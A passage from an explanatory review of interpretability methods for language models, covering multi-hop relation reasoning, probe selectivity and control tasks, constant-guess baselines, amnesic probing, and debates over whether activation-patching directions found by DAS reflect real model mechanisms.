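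They also traced how each relation reaches the answer. They changed one relation word in a story, then restored a single hidden state from the original and measured how far the original answer returned. In longer stories, information about the changed word began spreading to other positions at earlier layers, so models seem to use more layers to combine longer chains. But the researchers selected stories in which the change altered the model's answer, whether or not either answer was right, so the results don't show whether the model combines the information correctly.

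Fine-tuning on 1,000 stories made the process clearer. The researchers replaced names with labels such as "Person1" and tested combinations of relations that weren't in the training stories, so the models couldn't succeed by memorising names or combinations. All the models learned the task. Those with only small changes to their attention blocks also solved chains of 11 to 15 relations. Models in which every weight could change did worse on these longer chains and lost their general language ability.

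In the fine-tuned models, part of the information about early relations reached the end of the input through later relation words. The state at "sister" might therefore hold the combined relation so far, such as "daughter", although it could also just pass on the word "son". The fully fine-tuned models used more of their layers for this and brought in the first relation last. Their answers also emerged in later layers for longer chains. This would explain why they struggled with chains longer than those in their training, since they had few layers left.

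The number of relations overstates how hard the longest stories are. They stay within three generations and contain more siblings, and adding a sibling usually doesn't change the answer. A model could do well on them partly by learning which words to ignore.

Other kinds of chain are harder. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), researchers gave models three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, then asked for the birth year of one of these other people. Models answered the one-step version correctly 99% to 100% of the time. On the two-step version, most stayed near the 33% expected from guessing, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. The ability seems to be only beginning at this size, so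 larger models may well do better.

A model can recall each of two facts from its weights and still fail to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that models often retrieve the right bridge but later layers don't use it. One reason could be that the model finds the bridge too late, as when Feng, Russell and Steinhardt taught OLMo-7b new facts only in its last layers. Another could be the mismatch between predicting an entity and reading its name, because the bridge is the answer to one relation and the subject of the next.

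## When does a method find structure that the model lacks or does not use?

If a model computes the correct link between two facts but its later layers don't use it, a probe can still read the link from the hidden states, so the probe's success is poor evidence about how the model answers. A method can also give a positive result when the model lacks the structure, because a flexible probe can learn the answers itself and an intervention can push the network into a state that no text would produce. Researchers have checks for most of these errors, but the checks also miss some cases.

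### A probe that learns the task itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to name each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model older than BERT. They then trained the same probes on a control task, which gives every distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45. "Dog" might be an adverb wherever it appears. The random tags follow no rule, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

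$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learns random tags almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was more accurate on the first layer just because individual words are easier to recognise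 there.

Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a standard check, but the design of the control task has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy for the control is simply to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The likely reason is that hidden states identify the word, which is all the control task requires, so a high control score needn't come from the probe's own capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can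 be encoded given the hidden states, and reports that this doesn't require the same tuning of the probe.

A control can also target one particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could predict success fairly well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

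Testing a relation's map on new subjects guards against memorised answers, but the map can still learn which answers are common. We could estimate how much this adds to its score by shuffling the answers among the subjects before fitting, then testing the map on new subjects.

### A constant guess that passes

*Verified Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2026) reports what can happen without such a baseline. Its author fitted maps for six relations in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 2,000 examples of each, and applied them to 250 new subjects per relation. The author then compared each map's output with the hidden states of 16,648 entities.

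| Relation | Right answer in the nearest ten, without a map | In the nearest ten, with the map | Nearest of all, with the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22.4% | 24.4% | 16.8% |
| Country of citizenship | 0.0% | 73.2% | 39.6% |
| Continent | 0.0% | 79.2% | 37.2% |
| Native language | 0.0% | 89.6% | 65.2% |

The first column gives scores for the subject's own hidden state. For capitals, this state does nearly as well as the map, presumably because a country's hidden state is already close to its capital's. The author concludes that the maps identify kinds of things but not individuals, which fits the weak results for names of people and companies in GPT-J.

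The system then checked the maps' proposals against a knowledge graph, hiding the relation in question so that it couldn't look up the answer. It accepted a proposal only if at least two independent chains of other facts supported it. For native language, it accepted 55 proposals, and all were right.

The author later tried proposing "French" for every subject. The system accepted this answer 63 times, and 88.9% of those acceptances were correct. When the author proposed "United States" for every citizenship, the system accepted it 86 times, and 66.3% were correct. With these baselines, none of the six relations met the standard the author had set in advance, and the author withdrew the headline result.

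I think common answers probably don't explain all of the original result. If each of 55 proposals had an independent 88.9% chance of being right, all of them would be right only about 0.15% of the time. But the system may have accepted easier subjects when the maps made the proposals. A better test excluded the common answers and ran the maps on 62,000 subjects. It produced 696 accepted facts, compared with 32 with the wrong subjects and one with random directions. Outside sources covered 107 of a sample of 400, and 90.7% of those were right.

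The same report describes the related error of comparing the best of many candidates with too few random ones. A search through about 396,000 directions in the feed-forward weights found directions that promote each of 13 target programming expressions. None of the 500 random directions used for comparison succeeded, but the advantage disappeared when the random search was as large as the real one. Similarly, a search through 24,576 sparse autoencoder features matched 41 to known categories, but random directions produced 23 matches under the same rules. With a stricter test, both numbers fell to zero.

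### Information that the model doesn't use

Neither kind of baseline shows whether the model uses what a probe decodes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues test this by removing the information and measuring how the model's predictions change. They train a linear classifier to predict a property, erase the directions it relies on, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. For a classifier that uses a single direction $w$, the erasure is

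$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\,w$$

In the two-dimensional example with France, Germany and Austria, the first coordinate determines the language. Erasing it leaves all three countries halfway between French and German on the language map. The erasure also moves France and Germany to the same point, so the model could no longer distinguish Paris from Berlin. A drop in performance after erasure therefore doesn't prove that the model needed the property we meant to remove.

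Elazar and colleagues use two controls for this. One erases the same number of random directions. The other gives the model back the correct value of the property and retrains the last step to see whether that repairs the damage. They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, which identified 94% of words correctly before any erasure.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words right after erasure | After random erasure |
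|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes found phrase boundaries easily, but erasing that information did not reduce accuracy. Erasing parts of speech clearly did more damage than erasing random directions. Erasing dependencies cut accuracy to 7.1%, but this is much weaker evidence that the model uses them than it appears. The method erased 738 of the 768 dimensions, and erasing that many at random reduced accuracy almost as much. Restoring the dependency information raised accuracy only to 73.8%, so the erasure had also removed other information.

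These figures are for words that BERT could see. When the words were masked, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. So whether a model uses a property can depend on the task. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The method erases only what a linear classifier can find, so a property could survive in a nonlinear form.

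*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a study in which a linear probe could decode the moral framing of a text from a model's hidden states. The direction the probe found was nearly perpendicular to the one that determined the model's moral judgements, and the framing had no measurable effect on those judgements.

### An intervention that opens a new route

An intervention that changes the answer seems to settle whether the model uses a direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that it may not. They study patching, which copies part of a hidden state from one prompt into another. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two states and $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from $A$ into $B$ gives

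$$h_B' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

The paper's smallest example is a network that copies a number. It turns the input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and computes its output as twice the second coordinate plus the third. The first coordinate is disconnected, meaning it never affects the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The third coordinate, which normally carries the signal, stays at 1. The output changes because the patch uses the difference in the disconnected first coordinate to make the dormant second coordinate nonzero.

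Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. If a text says that Mary and John went to the store and continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. Here, the patch should make the model respond as if the names had appeared in the opposite order. The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the scores of the two names. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

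| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the block's output matrix erases. Copying the block's whole state made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. They also found an effective direction in the feed-forward block after replacing its weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that DAS can succeed where the model has learned nothing relevant.

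The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. Changing activations along a trained direction could move the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome in the model's answers, but the effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed. Makelov and colleagues show that weight edits like ROME's act in nearly the same way as these activation changes, which would help explain why such edits can succeed at layers where causal tracing finds little.

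### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They consider it normal for networks to represent things along directions that mix disconnected and active parts, since nothing prevents a network's states from having components that later layers do not use.

They argue that the test fails even on the copying network's third coordinate, which clearly carries the signal. Removing the part of the direction (0, 0, 1) that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5.

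This calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, the hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the problem worse, but rescaling removes it. In the copying network, though, the test still can't distinguish the misleading direction from the faithful one. Both pass, because with only one output, every direction has the same active part after rescaling. Makelov and colleagues say that the labels "misleading" and "faithful" are arbitrary in such a small network, because rotating its coordinates can make the misleading direction the faithful one.

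Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The feed-forward patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that several components usually contribute to a task like this, so one that moves the scores halfway still matters. Both teams found that patching the residual stream at the same layer changed the answer much more often, in 70% to 75% of cases.

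In their experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this only finds a way to make the model return a chosen answer. I agree that a successful edit here wouldn't be evidence about a relation, even if it worked through the model's normal pathway, because the direction was never tested on other facts. But the experiment does show how easily a search can find an edit that succeeds.

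### How common are hidden routes?

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from a network's usual states, which don't affect its behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to test whether researchers can tell the two kinds of departure apart. Without an intervention, the pathways are inactive on all the test prompts, so switching them off after an intervention shows whether the intervention's effect depended on them.

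DAS readily found the planted pathways. In a task about gendered pronouns, 81% to 100% of its successes came mostly through these pathways when they were of the kinds easiest to detect. Liu and Chen designed the pathways to have large effects, so this result doesn't show how often DAS goes wrong in ordinary models. But they tested the interventions on prompts held out from training, so it does show that good performance on new prompts doesn't rule out this kind of error.

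On the pronoun task, the most common measures of how far an edited state lies from natural ones did worse than chance at picking out the misleading successes. A better check is to limit every later neuron to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer and measure how much of the edit's effect disappears. This worked well when individual neurons left their usual range, but was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

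In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammatical task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that normally carry the information. Hidden routes of this kind seem rare in ordinary use, although the check would miss many that involve only unusual combinations of neuron values within the normal range.

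### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every trained direction with a copy of the whole hidden state at the same place. Copying requires no training, so its effect comes from the network alone.

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two hidden states and $w$ the gradient of the score gap between two answers. For small changes, patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the gap by

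$$e(d) \approx (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w^\top\Delta$, the effect of copying the whole state. Copying along one direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole state only if the combined effect of the other directions is negative. For example, if $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, copying the whole state has an effect of 1. Copying along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and copying along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The larger effect doesn't mean that the halfway direction represents anything more cleanly.

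DAS usually trains with a loss that keeps falling as the effect grows, which favours such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters, at the last state before the output. The directions DAS found typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of the whole state. When they changed only the loss, so that it was lowest when the effect matched that of the whole state, the effect was typically within about 3% of that target.

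Inside six smaller models, DAS exceeded the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, it changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of those effects were small. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps:

1. Measure the effect of the whole state, alone and in combination with another region.
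2. Report the trained direction's effect as a ratio to it, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
3. If only the trained direction has an effect, don't take it as evidence that the network uses that place.

They say that comparing effect sizes doesn't settle whether the excess is an illusion or a real but unused capacity. The comparison also can't replace the test for disconnected parts. It would miss the misleading direction in the copying network, which has exactly the same effect as the whole state. It would also flag the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues judged faithful, because that direction had a larger effect than the whole state.

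Hernandez and colleagues' edits look fairly good by these standards. They calculated the edits from the model's derivatives at other subjects, rather than training the edits to change the answer, and the edits worked about as often as replacing the whole hidden state. But they counted only whether the top answer changed, which can hide cases where an edit has a larger effect than the replacement. The calculation also doesn't ensure that real subjects differ along the edited directions.

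### Relations that nobody thought to look for

All these checks test relations that researchers have already chosen. Hernandez and colleagues' 47 relations have names that people find natural, but a network may not divide its knowledge the same way. It might use a single operation, finding the place most strongly associated with something, for capitals, headquarters and birthplaces. Separate probes for the three relations could all succeed, and we would count three structures instead of one. The checks would also miss any grouping that has no everyday name.

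Researchers can also supply the possible answers. In *Verified Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*, the maps worked when choosing among the graph's entities, but decoding their output with the model's own vocabulary succeeded at most 2% of the time. Amnesic probing also depends on researchers, because it can erase only properties for which someone has labels.

Some methods start without labels. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides hidden states into groups of directions so that the groups depend on each other as little as possible. The paper argues that patching these groups is less likely to activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, since the method doesn't select them for their effect on the output. That seems reasonable, but independence may be the wrong criterion for finding relations. A country's capital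 and its language are closely linked, so the method could put them in the same group even if the model retrieves them separately. People still have to work out what each group means.

With path expansions, researchers don't have to choose relations in advance, but the remainder can contain most of the computation. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its priorities from fully understanding networks' mechanisms towards research likely to help with AI safety within 18 months.

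The table lists the explanation that each check can rule out when a result passes it.

| Check | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random labels for the same words | The probe memorised the labels |
| Constant guess | The score came from common answers |
| Random search as large as the real one | The best candidate was a lucky find |
| Erasing a property, compared with random erasure | The model doesn't use the property at that layer |
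| Removing a direction's disconnected part | The effect depends on differences that later layers ignore |
| Copying the whole state | The effect is larger than the network itself produces there |
| Keeping later neurons in their normal range | The effect depends on unusually active neurons |
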